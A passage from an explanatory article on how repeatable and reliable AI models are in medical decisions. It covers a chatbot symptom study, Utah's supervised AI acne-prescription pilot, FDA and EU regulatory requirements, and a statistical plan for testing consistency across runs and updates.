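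CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?* reports that models given the scenarios directly identified likely conditions in about 95% of cases and recommended the right level of care in more than half. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users did no better than the control group.

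The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). In one case, two participants sent similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

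Either the small differences in wording or the random draw could explain these opposite replies. Running each message many times would show which. If one message nearly always led to "emergency care" and the other nearly always to "lie down", the wording would be responsible. If each message led to both replies, the random draw would be responsible.

Making the model more repeatable would not solve the problem of missing information. Suppose a bleed has two warning signs, a sudden start and a stiff neck, and each patient mentions each sign independently with a probability of 0.6. Only 36% of first messages would contain both. A perfectly repeatable model that never asked questions would give the other 64% the same advice every time, but that advice would be based on at most one of the signs. The model needs to ask about the missing sign, as the rule-based calculators described earlier do.

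MAI-DxO asks many questions, but its simulated patients are unusually helpful. The gatekeeper that answers for them has the whole file, can interpret medical terms and replies in clinical language. The participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what to mention. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the senior author, Adam Mahdi, as saying that medicine "is messy, is incomplete". The three models in that study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score with a simulated patient is weak evidence that they do.

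### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Restricting a model's options and checking its work can limit the harm when its answers vary. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes a pilot that does both, which began in Utah on 5 October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

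A short list of treatments applied to the skin limits the harm an error can cause. In every run, it excludes the most worrying acne drug, isotretinoin, a capsule that can cause severe birth defects. The system could still prescribe a cream to someone whose rash isn't acne, or miss a pregnancy that makes some acne creams unsuitable.

Approval in advance can stop both random and stable errors before they reach a patient, if the physician recognises them. Review afterwards finds the same errors, but by then the patient may already have started treatment. This delay is more acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using than for a blood thinner. The weekly sample mainly guards against later changes, such as a new version of the model or a different mix of patients.

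The table shows the chance that at least one example of an error appears at each stage. It assumes that the physician always recognises the error and that the weekly sample contains 20 prescriptions, an invented number.

| How often the error occurs | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 prescriptions | 99% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
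| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The first two stages should therefore expose common errors, but would probably miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. If an update after the 500th patient introduced an error into 1% of prescriptions, it would take more than five weeks on average for a weekly sample of 20 to include an example.

No stage directly measures whether the system would make the same decision again. The physician sees only one prescription per patient and can't tell from a reasonable one whether a second run would have chosen a different cream. Nolla could test this by running a sample of patients' answers through the system again. Switching between two equally suitable creams would hardly matter, but it would matter if the system sometimes prescribed a cream and sometimes referred the same patient to a doctor. The physician may also miss an omission if the patient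 never mentioned the important fact.

Utah has already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That program covers more drugs, but each decision is smaller because someone has already chosen the treatment and the patient has taken it.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance, published for comment in January 2025, defines repeatability and reproducibility but sets no minimum score for either. The agency recommends that manufacturers test a device on data not used to train it, report the uncertainty of the results, and plan how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding even in its final form, but the law behind it requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and effective.

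Under a 2016 US law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be excluded from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exclusion makes sense for a calculator that shows its formula, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose written explanation may leave out what changed the answer, as the experiments with misleading hints showed.

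European law is more explicit. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design software that ensures repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. It sets no numerical threshold, and the standard can differ with the intended use. A program that drafts letters could reasonably vary its wording, but a dose calculator would have to return the same dose whenever it is given the same inputs.

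The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both throughout the system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it. Errors of this last kind resemble what went wrong for the participants in Bean and colleagues' study. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

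In both places, whether device law covers a product depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use can fall outside these rules, even if thousands of people ask it medical questions.

### Why an update voids earlier tests

The results of a repeatability test apply only to the system tested. An update changes the model's parameters, which can change its answer when two options were nearly tied. Two versions can each be highly repeatable and still disagree, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did on six of the 50 ethical dilemmas.

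Nori and colleagues suggest that MAI-DxO reduces this problem because it works with models from several companies, so a hospital would not need to "version chase" each new release. But a program that works with many models does not give the same answers with all of them. IT之家 reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. A new model that improves the system that much can also change which patients the system misdiagnoses, so the hospital would need to retest the system with the new model.

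Regulators have a partial solution, which is to approve planned changes in advance. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can skip this review if the change is covered by an approved plan that lists the changes, the tests for each, and the results that count as a pass. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider set out in the first assessment.

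Such a plan works only if the manufacturer knows when the model changes. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model should use a fixed, dated version and get a written promise of notice before the provider withdraws it. While the old and new versions are both available, the company can run them on the same cases and list the patients whose answers differ. If the answers changed for 9 of 300 patients, doctors would have to review only those nine, and might find that five answers had improved and four had become worse. Accuracy would hardly change, but the four worse answers would show which kinds of patient the update had affected badly. The company should make the same comparison when the prompt, the retrieved documents or the number format changes.

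### A test plan

Suppose a model departs from its usual answer in a share r of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all give the usual answer is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest reversal rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n identical answers:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, the limit is 1 − 0.55, or 45%. The table gives the limit for longer tests and the chance that a model with a 1% reversal rate would pass.

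| Identical answers in a row | Reversal rate still possible | Chance that a 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. A single reversal in 300 runs raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

Three hundred runs on one patient would reveal a lot about that patient and nothing about anyone else. A hospital that wanted to use a model to recommend admission or discharge for pneumonia would do better to spread the runs out:

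| Check | Runs | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 recent patients, two identical runs each | 600 | Variation between runs |
| The same patients, with notes that a clinician has reworded | 300 | Sensitivity to wording |
| The same patients, with one decisive fact changed | 300 | Failure to respond to new information |
| 20 patients near the line between admission and discharge, 59 runs each | 1,180 | Near-ties |
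| Doctors' verdicts on the first answer for each of the 300 | None | Stable errors |

If all 300 pairs of identical runs agree, the average rate of disagreement is probably below 1%. Even then, there could be a small group of patients for whom the model gives each of two answers half the time. If 2% of patients were in such a group and the model never varied on the rest, 1% of pairs would disagree on average, and there would still be about a 5% chance that all 300 pairs agreed. This is why the plan includes 59 runs on each of the 20 borderline patients.

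The hospital should not require a perfect result on those 20. A model with a 1% reversal rate has a 55% chance of giving 59 identical answers on each one, so it would fail about nine of them. The hospital would do better to use the failures to describe which patients' cases should go to a doctor.

Some systems, such as a model at temperature zero with fixed-order arithmetic or a service that reuses stored replies, will pass the first check automatically, so the reworded notes are the real test of their consistency. If a system does vary between runs, the hospital should compare the number of answers that change after rewording with the number that change between identical runs.

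Computing for all 2,380 runs would cost about $360, based on the figure of about 15 cents per case that Nori and colleagues give for their system. Clinicians' time would cost far more, because they would have to reword 300 sets of notes, choose a decisive fact for each patient and judge the first answers. After an update, the hospital could reuse the notes and verdicts, although it should replace some of the cases if anyone has adjusted the system to do well on them.

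### How much variation to allow

A random sample of patients gives almost no information about how often a model makes the most dangerous errors. If 1% of people with a severe headache have a bleed around the brain, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. A model that sends all three to hospital could still send home up to 63% of patients with a bleed (the upper 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The hospital would have to collect confirmed cases of bleeds and test the model on them separately.

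The damage from a given reversal rate depends on how many patients it can harm and whether anyone notices in time. Suppose 10,000 people with severe headaches use a system, and about 100 of them have a bleed. If the system sends a patient with a bleed home in 1% of runs, on average one of those 100 goes home with it. If a system for choosing acne creams changed its choice in 1% of runs, about 100 of 10,000 patients would get a cream other than its usual choice. If both creams were suitable, few of those patients would be harmed, and those who were could stop using the cream.

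No regulator has set limits for individual tasks. The limits suggested below depend on whether the task has a right answer and whether a mistake can be undone.

| Task | What a changed answer could do | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a discharge letter for a doctor to sign | Change the wording | No limit on wording, but the facts must match the record |
| Choosing between acne creams | Give the patient another suitable treatment | A few changes in 100, with review afterwards |
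| Extracting a patient's weight to calculate a dose | Cause an overdose | Two extractions must match, or a nurse checks the record |
| Deciding whether a severe headache needs emergency care | Send home a patient with a bleed | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with a bleed sent home |
| Advising on a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | Raise the risk of a bleed or a stroke | A doctor decides after seeing the case for each option |
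| Suggesting rare diseases to a specialist | Add or remove an idea | No limit, and several runs are better than one |

Variation among doctors is a useful comparison for the middle of this table, but it should not be the basis for every limit. A fault in a widely used model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor who sometimes misreads a weight affects only her own patients.

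The standard for headaches may be too strict for any test to confirm. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a hospital would have to test the model on about 3,000 patients with confirmed bleeds and find no errors, and few hospitals could collect that many cases. Running the model 100 times on each of 30 cases would produce the same number of answers, but the results would apply only to those 30 patients. A hospital that cannot prove the rate could instead have ordinary software ask every patient whether the headache was severe and came on suddenly, and send everyone who answers yes to emergency care whatever the model recommends.
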